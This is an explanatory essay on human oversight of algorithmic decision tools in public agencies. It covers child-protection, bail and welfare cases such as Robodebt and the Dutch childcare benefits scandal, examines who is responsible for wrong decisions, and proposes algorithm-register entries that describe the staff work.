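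This example is hypothetical, but the journal article has some evidence for its first half. After the tool was introduced, staff closed fewer cases in which a court then removed a child within six months, and the fall was larger for white children (22%) than for Black children (11%). That would fit with the tool helping staff notice high-risk white families they used to overlook. However, this measure relies on removals, which the tool was built to predict, so it is weaker evidence of safety than the Colorado hospital data.

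It is also unclear how much the tool narrowed the gap. The revised figures in the table above show a fall of only 0.7 points, but they count children instead of reports and cover a much shorter period. In the journal article, the gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the year the county introduced the tool, then widened again, although it stayed smaller among the riskiest reports. Two of the article's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county and have interests in a data analytics company.

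The improvement was concentrated among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the racial gap in investigations fell by 6 points, or about 65%. In that range, the county usually investigates by default unless a supervisor overrides it. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default helped by limiting the effect of human bias. If they are right, it is difficult to credit overrides for the improvement, which was clearest where the county made overriding hardest.

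### Judges who overrode lenient recommendations

Evidence from American courts is much less favourable to overrides. In 2011 Kentucky required its courts to use a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. According to a report from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the associated recommendations, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

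Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of an initial increase in releases had disappeared by 2016. It adds that the law had given judges more freedom to ignore the recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how they used that freedom.

The economist Alex Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Cheng and colleagues, who contrast this research with their own, report that bail decisions became more racially unequal than they had been before the algorithm, and more unequal than the algorithm's recommendations. Overrides widened the racial gap in this case, the opposite of what happened in Allegheny County.

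Another Kentucky study, by the law professor Megan Stevenson in 2018, similarly found that judges were more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and override a similar one for a Black defendant. But Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies from the wider literature, including a later one by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, that together gave mixed results on whether algorithms make disparities worse than human decisions do.

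The Kentucky findings cover judges' decisions but not what defendants did after release. A judge may know something about a defendant that the score leaves out, so two people with the same score do not always deserve the same treatment. But this could explain the whole pattern only if the missing facts counted against Black defendants much more often than against white defendants. A court that believes they did should be able to show it from the reasons judges gave.

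Albright's research also separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that Kentucky had used risk assessments since 1976, so judges already had the predictions when the recommendations were introduced. Although the recommendations gave judges no new information about risk, a lenient one increased lenient bail by 50%. Albright's explanation is that if a defendant is arrested again, the judge can defend the mistake more easily after following a recommendation than after going against it.

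### Three Dutch experiments

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) used three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people treat advice from an algorithm differently from advice from a person, which court records cannot easily show. Participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had.

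The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. If they had automation bias, they should have followed the low score more often when they thought it came from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
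| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the experiments found automation bias. In the first two, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the civil servants were significantly less willing to follow an algorithm than to follow a consultant.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, using an ethnic stereotype. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname, El Amrani. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score and let her go, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch name. The evidence for this difference is fairly thin. It is significant at the usual 0.05 level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction of the difference. On the more common two-sided test, the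 p-value is 0.08.

Algorithms did not make the effect worse. When participants thought the score came from consultants, 12.9% followed it for El Amrani and 6.2% for the teacher with a Dutch name. When they thought it came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The experiment was too small to establish that the two patterns differ, but it does not support the idea that an algorithm encourages people to act on their prejudices.

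The researchers expected civil servants to follow the score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan name, but only 5.0% did, against 8.3% when she had a Dutch one. The civil servants took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The authority had used a self-learning model that took nationality into account, and many of the families had dual nationality. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of how government uses algorithms.

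Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. One result supports the claim that they became warier. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% followed the consultants', a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced, especially since a panel linked to the government had invited them. We cannot tell from the experiment whether they were equally careful at work, or how long any such care lasted.

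The scandal is stronger evidence about human review than the experiment is. Tax officials manually checked every application the model flagged and could ask the family for more information. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the model's selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory, so the officials added to the harm when they could have corrected the model.

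All three experiments measured whom people trust, not whether they decide well. About nine in ten participants rejected the score, but the exercise had no correct answer. The researchers had told everyone that the score was 95% accurate, so following it was not obviously a mistake. Participants also had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, a warning that a caseworker who sees only a number does not get. In online experiments by Yiling Chen and Ben Green, people without legal training followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Green has since argued against relying on human oversight as a safeguard.

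### Conditions that may make the difference

Colorado's caseworkers and Kentucky's judges differed in too many ways for any single comparison to explain why one group used a tool well and the other did not. Four conditions come up repeatedly in the research: whether staff have information the tool lacks, how much time they have, whether they discuss the case, and how free they are to disagree with the tool.

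The case for independent information is the most plausible, but nobody has tested it directly in a working agency. The Colorado agency kept the tool's data narrow, partly to remind caseworkers that they had something to contribute. Access to the correct records probably helped Allegheny's call workers cope with the software fault that produced wrong scores. But all the staff in both places had the information, so there was no comparison group without it. Extra information can also do harm. In the second Dutch experiment, the only extra thing participants learned about El Amrani was her surname.

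The effect of discussion time is also untested. In Colorado, the benefit was concentrated among reports that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes, but those were the difficult reports, and their difficulty may explain the benefit. To learn whether time matters, an agency would have to give some teams more time than others for similar cases.

The evidence on group discussion is slightly better. The Colorado teams varied in size from day to day, and Grimon and Mills found that larger teams using the tool reduced some disparities more, with no clear difference in how much harm they prevented. The agency did not choose team sizes at random, and the trial could not compare groups with individuals because no caseworker decided alone. Grimon and Mills also cite a laboratory experiment in which groups using AI advice made fairer decisions than individuals.

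Freedom to disagree is the condition with the most evidence, but the results conflict. Albright compared decisions before and after recommendations were introduced and found that they pressured judges to agree. Colorado's caseworkers saw a score without a recommendation and used it well. But Kentucky's judges were free to depart from their recommendations, and did so in a way that disadvantaged Black defendants. In Allegheny County, the racial gap narrowed most where overriding was hardest. Freedom to disagree seems to help when staff know a relevant fact that the tool lacks, and to do harm when they have only an impression of the person.

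An auditor can look for this difference without running a trial, starting by comparing override rates by race, sex or nationality among cases with the same score or recommendation. If the rates differ, the auditor should read the reasons staff gave. Someone can check a reason such as "The father is in prison and has no contact with the child." A pattern of reasons that nobody can check, such as "Family seems chaotic," in cases from one group would be a serious warning.

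An agency that wants firmer evidence could randomly assign its teams to work under different conditions. For example, half could write down a decision before they see the score, and the agency could judge the results using another public body's records. Small agencies would struggle to do this alone. The Colorado trial followed 4,681 children and only just detected an effect on its main measure. A council with a few hundred cases a year would have to join with others or choose an outcome more common than a hospital visit, such as whether a refused claimant wins on appeal.

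## Establishing who is responsible for a wrong decision

Someone whose benefits an agency has wrongly stopped needs to know who made the mistake and who must correct it, and these may be different people. A trial can show that staff using a tool decide well on average, but that is little help to the person affected.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Responsible" can mean that someone helped cause an error, is legally answerable for it, is blamed for it, or could have prevented it. An investigator needs separate evidence for each. For instance, an official's name on a refusal letter shows that they took part in the decision, but not that they could have spotted the mistake.

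Suppose a supplier sends a benefits agency a software update that counts a one-off back payment as monthly income. The agency installs it without testing it on old cases, because the minister has promised savings by April. The tool recommends stopping a man's housing benefit. An official who sees only "income above limit" on the screen accepts the recommendation, and a supervisor approves it in a batch of 60.

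| Who | Part in causing the error | Legally answerable to | Likely blame | Chance to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Accepted the recommendation | Their employer | High, because the claimant deals with them | Small, unless they had time to open the full file |
| Supervisor | Approved 60 cases at once | Their employer | Some, if the claimant complains | Moderate, by checking a few files in each batch |
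| Department | Installed the update untested | The claimant, through appeals and the courts | Low, until many people come forward | Large, because a test on old cases would probably have exposed the fault |
| Minister | Set the deadline | Parliament, and sometimes the courts | Low, until there is a scandal | Moderate, by allowing time for testing |
| Supplier | Wrote the faulty update | The department, under its contract | Low, unless the department names it | Large, by testing the update before release |

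The law varies between countries. British courts, for example, let authorised officials exercise many powers that Parliament has given to a minister. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) warns against assuming that this principle extends to software. A department may therefore be held responsible for using a tool at all, even if every official used it carefully.

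In this example the official is the easiest person to blame and the worst placed to prevent the error.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title term for situations in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

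One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators estimated it from a tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error", although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks while knowing about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

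Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they got more of the blame than their share of control justified. Formal rules can have the same effect. US aviation rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft, even when the autopilot controls almost the entire flight. When an agency writes that an officer "makes the final decision", it similarly assigns responsibility without establishing how much the officer could have done.

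Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the facts took months of inquiries to emerge and that the technicians could not see the fault themselves. Her article covers public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. It gives good reason to check whether blame matches control in a particular case, but it does not establish how often the two diverge.

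### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, while the rest either protect officials' discretion or call for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all 41 policies assume people can check the software's decisions, and that most research suggests people cannot.

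People tend to follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green thinks these errors come partly from the task itself. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

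If Green is right, promising human oversight does harm because it makes people comfortable with tools they would otherwise reject. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, an assessment that California's prisons also use, but it still allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores in sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

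The promise of human oversight also gives agencies and suppliers somebody else to blame. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, the service called the algorithm's result a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. His department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more careful, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

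Better reviewers would not fully solve this problem. A surveillance tool might violate people's rights even when it identifies everyone correctly, and competent review would make the tool easier to defend.

Green's remedy is "institutional oversight", which requires the agency to justify the tool before using it. The agency must first show that the tool does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. Then it considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the tool is unreliable, staff should decide without it. If the decision needs little judgement and the tool is reliable, software can do most of the decision-making. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the tool improves their decisions.

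Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants staff to oversee a tool would have to test whether people can do this, first in quick experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. It would also need a plan for monitoring those staff afterwards. Finally, it would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology.

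Green would still hold frontline officials responsible for their conduct. But if managers introduced a bad tool without evidence that anyone could oversee it, Green would not let them blame staff for failing to oversee it.

### The case for keeping staff authority

Managers could misuse this argument to justify taking away staff's power to override a tool because they oversee it poorly. In some offices, such as the child-protection teams in Colorado and Allegheny County, this would probably remove a useful check. Sales also supports keeping people involved, especially in welfare and social housing, because they act as "safety-valves" when a rule produces an unfair result in an unusual case.

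Green cited the early Allegheny study as an exception, but he wrote before the Colorado trial, and the research on child protection is now less one-sided than his article suggests. Kentucky's judges still fit his argument well. He rejects simply removing human oversight, and disagrees with its defenders mainly about the burden of proof. He would presume that oversight fails until an agency shows otherwise, while most current policies presume that it works.

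A small council could not afford a trial like Colorado's, so under Green's presumption it might have to do without a tool that would have prevented injuries to children. That risk seems acceptable when the tool is new and nobody has tested it anywhere. The presumption is a much weaker reason to take authority away from staff who are already catching errors, since an agency should also have to justify removing an existing check.

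### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings that welfare recipients reported with their tax records. Compliance officers then reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand. The Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, largely replaced this review with software that relied on income averaging.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. A compliance officer could have found the error by checking her payslips or calling her employer. Instead, recipients had to prove that the debts were wrong, The Canberra Times reports. Some debts dated back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary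 by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. People might therefore need payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists early warnings from staff that the inquiry uncovered. In 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, expressed reservations about the lack of testing. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, raised concerns in early 2016, months before the department launched the online system nationally. She believed the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. Nobody acted on her warnings, and she retired in mid-2017. Other public servants told the inquiry that they had felt silenced, and some left the public service.

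The scheme continued until November 2019. The New Daily (2024) reports that it recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people and that several suicides have been linked to it. The state was legally answerable, and in 2020 the government agreed to pay A$1.8 billion of taxpayers' money in repayments and compensation to settle a class action.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Department staff had conceived the scheme and put it to the minister in February 2015, according to the overview reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission found that the minister, Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet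 to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. He rejected this finding.

A separate inquiry then examined the conduct of sixteen public servants and ended with the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024). SBS reports 12 breaches by Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the department, and 13 by her successor, Renée Leon. Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice and failing to respond properly to whistleblowers. Both women had already left the public service, so nobody could demote or dismiss them. The inquiry also found breaches by ten people it did not name. The National Anti-Corruption Commission considered corruption separately, and its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), did not appear until March 2026.

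The official findings placed much of the blame on people at the top, who had the power to stop the scheme. But the department also had something like a moral crumple zone. SBS reports that some senior people deflected accountability after delegating unmanageable amounts of work to junior staff. Welfare recipients were in an even worse position, because for years the department treated its own calculation errors as their debts.

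Robodebt supports part of each argument about oversight. Leaders had chosen an unlawful method and, as Green would expect, officers could not have made it lawful by reviewing individual cases. But experienced staff recognised the fault, so removing their checks and ignoring their warnings made the harm much worse. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that frontline staff have a real say in the design of new programmes and that managers have a process for answering their feedback. It also recommended that the government open the business rules behind automated decisions to independent experts and consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

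The case also shows a weakness in Green's remedy. An elected government had approved Robodebt, so requiring democratic approval would not necessarily have stopped it. Publishing the averaging method beforehand might have been more effective, because welfare lawyers could have explained what was wrong with it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the childcare benefit applications that the tax authority's model flagged. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority gave these officials no information about why the model had scored a family as high risk.

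An official in this position had a reason to be suspicious but nothing specific to check. If they had known what raised the score, they could have asked for a missing signature or disregarded a score raised by nationality. The review was therefore a poor safeguard against the model's bias, even when the official took it seriously.

This does not excuse the discrimination in the officials' own investigations. The model only selected which applications received attention. Much of the financial ruin came later, when the authority demanded that people repay a whole year's benefits over small mistakes. The courts upheld this strict reading of the law for years.

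In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report on the scandal, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, but the data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in December 2021. None of these outcomes identified a frontline official as personally at fault.

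Fining the whole authority seems fairer than punishing the caseworker closest to the decision, but it does not distinguish between officials who acted differently. An official who asked why a family had a high score and got no reply is less culpable than one who ignored documents proving that the family was entitled to the money.

### Whom the public blames

Some scholars, including Albright, expect officials to follow algorithms' recommendations to protect themselves from blame if a decision goes wrong. But the public may still blame them.

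In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge had decided alone, while others read that the judge had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

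The first experiment combined samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants blamed the judge slightly more when the judge had followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation (by about 9 points on a 100-point scale) or rejected its advice to imprison the man (by about 6 points). Advice from a probation officer had a similar effect. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the algorithm made no significant difference either way. Together, the results suggest that an algorithm's advice did little to protect the judge, and that rejecting it attracted little extra blame.

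When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, participants who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. Some evidence also suggests that people blamed a judge who followed the algorithm because they thought judges should use their own judgement, though the researchers warn that this result is not very robust.

The type of mistake may matter too. Other experiments, on biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, found that people held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, much as they did with a human adviser. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies in which blame for an algorithm's users depended more on how harmful a decision seemed, while blame for its developers depended more on whether the decision seemed fair. If the same holds for government, people might mostly blame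 a caseworker for an eviction and a supplier for a score that counts nationality.

All these participants reacted to invented cases and had no power over the officials. A caseworker has more reason to worry about a manager, who controls their job and may count their overrides. Judges may also follow recommendations because they expect this to protect them from blame, even if they misjudge how the public would react.

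Another experiment tests Green's claim that a promise of oversight makes people accept bad tools. Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, recruited 294 people online to rate the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. Each person rated 30 short descriptions, which stated that between 10% and 50% of the decisions were wrong. A separate group of 305 rated decisions made by people.

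| What participants read | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, with no notice or oversight | −26.4 |
| Algorithm, with notice to citizens | −3.9 |
| Algorithm, with a professional overseeing it | 8.9 |
| Human decision | −8.7 |

The descriptions did not say whether the professional had corrected any mistakes, and the researchers varied the error rate independently of the oversight. The presence of an overseer alone made the decisions seem more legitimate, and the increase over simple notice was larger for parole, policing and healthcare than for pothole repair. The sample was not nationally representative, and rating a decision as legitimate is different from excusing the people behind it. Still, the result supports Green fairly directly, because people gave credit for oversight without any evidence that it worked.

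### What missing records do to an appeal

By the time the man who lost his housing benefit appeals, the department has fixed the update, and his file shows the correct income. The agency has kept only the refusal, the date and the official's user name. The department insists that staff could always open the full file, but the official remembers seeing only "income above limit".

| Missing evidence | What the claimant cannot prove | What the official cannot prove |
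|---|---|---|
| The data and software version from that day | The tool miscounted the payment | The error existed before they opened the case |
| The screen the official saw | The agency based its decision on a single line | The screen hid the payment |
| The official's permissions | Someone could have corrected the figure | They had no power to change it |
| A log of what the official opened | Nobody read the file | They did read it |

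The man may still get his money back by producing bank statements. But nobody can establish whether the supplier, the department or the official caused the error, and only the official's name is on the decision.

Missing records can also harm the agency. Sales suggests that an official could lawfully use a tool to help exercise a discretionary power if they can show that their oversight was meaningful, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. An official can hardly show this from memory, months and hundreds of cases later. Courts are also wary of reasons that a public body supplies after someone challenges its decision, particularly when no record from the time supports them.

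The claimant has a harder task in judicial review, where a British court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, usually without retaking the decision. The court relies mostly on written evidence and does not normally order the body to hand over documents. Instead, the body has a "duty of candour" to explain the relevant facts, even those that damage its case. Claimants normally have to apply promptly, and within three months at most. The person who asked for the IPIC user guides waited nearly a year for redacted copies, so a claimant who waited for a similar request to be answered before applying would have missed the deadline.

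Sales proposes several ways to make this fairer. Courts could extend the deadline when a tool's workings are hidden, and the duty of candour could begin before the claim, while the claimant is still finding out whether they have a case. If there are signs of a wider fault, the court could require the authority to explain how the whole system works and what results it produces, since only the authority has that information. Courts can already draw unfavourable conclusions against a party that fails to call a witness who could explain the facts. Sales also expects design documents and training manuals to become more important as evidence.

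These suggestions come from a judge's lecture, so a claimant cannot rely on them as rulings. Sales is also cautious about letting courts review entire systems. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a general test of whether a system creates an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because courts are badly equipped to judge the statistics. A claimant with strong evidence that a tool often makes mistakes may therefore still have to prove that it made one in their case.

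Many people instead challenge benefit decisions in a tribunal, which can re-examine the facts and replace the decision. This is better for the claimant, but the agency may learn nothing from it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the agency alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the tribunal's successor publish its important first-instance decisions on social security. Otherwise, an agency can repeatedly lose the same argument while its software keeps producing the same debts.

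## Writing a record that describes the staff work

Nobody could establish who had caused the housing benefit error because the agency had kept so little evidence. An agency has to collect this evidence before anyone appeals, and it can publish much of it. It should choose what to publish based on who will read it.

### Choosing the readers

Rotterdam publishes a register of the algorithms it uses. De Troya and colleagues report that the city's Court of Auditors examined the register in 2024 and concluded that it was unclear who its readers should be. They add that auditors and academics have found municipal registers either not detailed enough to be useful or too technical for citizens.

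*Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, on the trade site Gemeente.nu, quotes the auditor Van Asselt, who called Rotterdam's internal oversight weak and criticised how little the city told residents. In October 2025 Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) promised to publish all its documents on how it governs algorithms. Publishing them should help specialists learn the city's rules but leaves open who the register is for.

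Few citizens will probably ever read an algorithm register record. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of the Dutch national register for the interior ministry, covers 43 conversations with potential users. Only four were with citizens, compared with eight with regulators and eight with specialists or academics. Participants recommended separating basic, more detailed and technical information. They also said that people with a problem often know which organisation they are dealing with, but not what its algorithm is called.

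An agency could therefore put two sentences about the tool and a link to the full entry in its decision letters, and write the entry for people who help claimants or check the agency's work. It would not matter much that most claimants never opened the entry, as long as their advisers did.

### What to include

The staff who maintain a register cannot write such an entry alone. At the municipality that uses Avola, they get their information from the product owner, who commissions the tool and manages its development. A product owner may know which rules the software applies but not how long a caseworker spends on a file.

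| What to publish | Who could supply it | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the output | The manager of the team that uses the tool | Compare it with job adverts and the job titles on decision letters |
| What they see | The trainer, with a screenshot of a made-up case | Request the user guide, or help a claimant request their own file |
| What they may change | The system administrator, from the permission settings | Search appeal decisions for figures that officials could not correct |
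| Time per case | The manager, from the software's logs | Divide the hours on the staff rota by the number of cases |
| Training | The trainer | Request the test, and ask the staff union what the course covered |
| Override rate, with its denominator | An analyst, from the decision log | Recalculate it from monthly totals |
| Error checks | The team that rechecks decisions | Compare the errors with successful appeals |
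| How staff handle doubtful cases | The officials who decide them | Ask advice charities what happened to clients with missing records |
| Who answers for the result | A senior official, with the legal department | Write to that person with a question, and request the supplier's contract |

Agencies may already have some of these figures. The Canadian register's entry for ProteBee, a tool for analysts, includes a promise to cut processing time by at least 50%, according to Das and colleagues. The department would probably need to measure processing time to know whether it had halved, so it should be able to publish the time in minutes.

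The entry also needs a date and a software version. A civil society participant in the Avola study could not tell whether the municipality's risk assessments still applied to the version in use. If the agency has not measured something, it should write "not measured". Participants in the ICTU study found empty fields irritating and wanted organisations to explain them.

### One entry, written twice

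A short entry in an algorithm register can still describe staff work. In the Dutch Algoritmeregister, a short entry for software that finds personal data in documents explains that an employee has to look at every page before the software blacks anything out. Another short entry, for a check on whether someone's income is low enough for poverty benefits, has "Field not filled in" as its impact assessment.

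The tool, the council and all the figures below are invented. The first version follows the usual style.

> **RentGauge, Larkford Council (invented example)**
>
> RentGauge helps benefits officers check whether people are still entitled to housing benefit. It uses claims data and tax records. An officer always makes the final decision. The tool is in use, and its impact assessment is complete.

The second version includes the staff work.

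This invented record describes Larkford Council's use of RentGauge 4.2 in 2025. RentGauge compared the income on 24,000 housing benefit claims with tax records. It found no problem with 20,400 claims, and payments continued without an officer looking at those claims. It recommended stopping payment on 3,000 and could not assess 600 because records were missing. Seven officers handle the recommendations to stop payment. They see the income figure, its source and its date, and can open the full file. They can correct the figure or reject the recommendation without asking a supervisor, and they give a short reason for either accepting or rejecting it. The average case takes 12 minutes. Officers decided 2,900 of these cases and rejected the recommendation in 348 (12%). The other 100 people withdrew their claims first. Two specialists decide the claims with missing records, and payments continue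 in the meantime. Officers take a one-day course and a test on ten old cases, four of which contain errors. On average they find three of the four. A separate team rechecked 200 randomly chosen stopped payments and found that 14 (7%) should have continued. It also rechecked 200 of the claims that no officer had seen and found that 4 (2%) were overpaid. Of the 95 people who appealed against a stopped payment, 38 won. The Head of Benefits answers for these results, and the supplier must correct software faults within ten working days.

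### What three readers could do with it

Suppose Larkford stops a woman's benefit because her income is "above the limit". She learns from the first version only that an officer made the decision. She learns from the second that the officer saw an income figure with a source and a date, so she can ask for all three. If the figure is out of date, she can send a payslip to the officer, who has the power to correct it. The 12% override rate won't help her, because it doesn't show whether her own income figure was right.

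An ombudsman could compare the number of wrong decisions with the number of successful appeals. Officers stopped 2,552 payments. If 7% of those decisions were wrong, about 180 people lost money they were entitled to, although with a sample of 200 the estimate ranges from roughly 110 to 290. Only 38 people won an appeal. Even at the bottom of the range, most of the people affected did not get their money back by appealing, so the ombudsman could ask the council to look for them instead of waiting for them to complain.

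A record that describes the staff work may suit ombudsmen better than a technical description. One ombudsman in the Avola study thought the existing register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The ombudsman staff cared more about what happened to the citizen than about how the system worked.

An auditor could start by checking the average of 12 minutes per case against the staff rota. At that average, 2,900 cases would take 580 hours. If the rota contains only 290 hours for this work, officers cannot be spending more than six minutes on each case on average. The auditor would also notice that "an officer always makes the final decision" was untrue for 20,400 claims. If 2% of those claims are overpaid, about 400 people may later have to repay money. The 2% estimate is based on only four errors, so the auditor should ask for a larger sample before drawing a conclusion.

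### How the form can change the agency

Completing the second version could be useful even if nobody outside the council read it. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people at Dutch public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups, and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that public bodies disclosed information selectively and that the watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful. But she found a potential "disciplining effect" on the organisations completing them. She concludes that registers are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" but not yet a meaningful tool for transparency.

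Kari Spijker, algorithm specialist at the ACM, the Dutch consumer and competition regulator, told NL Digital Government that registering algorithms had forced the organisation to ask what it counted as an algorithm. A form with a field for error checks could similarly force organisations to examine their staff work. The Avola municipality, which did not track errors, would have had to start counting them or admit publicly that it didn't.

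Nieuwenhuizen's evidence is about organisations and does not show that registers improve decisions about individual people. The methods slide in *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), which covers an earlier stage of the research, lists interviews with six managers, seven people from oversight authorities and seven from watchdog groups. It lists no frontline officials, who would be the best people to ask whether a register had changed anything in their office.

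Record-keeping can also change work in ways nobody intended. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The title is their term for an organisation rearranging its work to produce the records that accountability requires. Fifty-eight respondents agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. One said that employees "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant".

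However, 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. An auditor who saw only the final records would have missed this, so a decision log should preserve every change and its timestamp.

The survey is a warning about what can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens in government. Chappidi and colleagues recruited participants online from sectors such as commerce and finance, and most had five years' experience or less. Each of the 23 reports could concern a single employee or a whole department. Much of the resistance may have been to ordinary management, since only 31% of participants said their organisation kept records for legal or regulatory reasons.

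### What could go wrong

In early 2022, when the British transparency standard was still voluntary, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed ten people from UK police organisations and six from commercial ones for *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*. Many feared that writing entries for the standard would take too much staff time. One commercial interviewee was less sympathetic to this concern, saying "we should be doing that anyway" because forces needed to answer the same questions for themselves.

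For RentGauge, the error checks would take the most staff time. At half an hour each, the 400 rechecks would take 200 hours, or about 27 working days a year. That seems reasonable for a tool that may have caused 180 people to lose their benefit. Before signing the contract, when they have the most bargaining power, agencies should also decide what information the supplier must provide.

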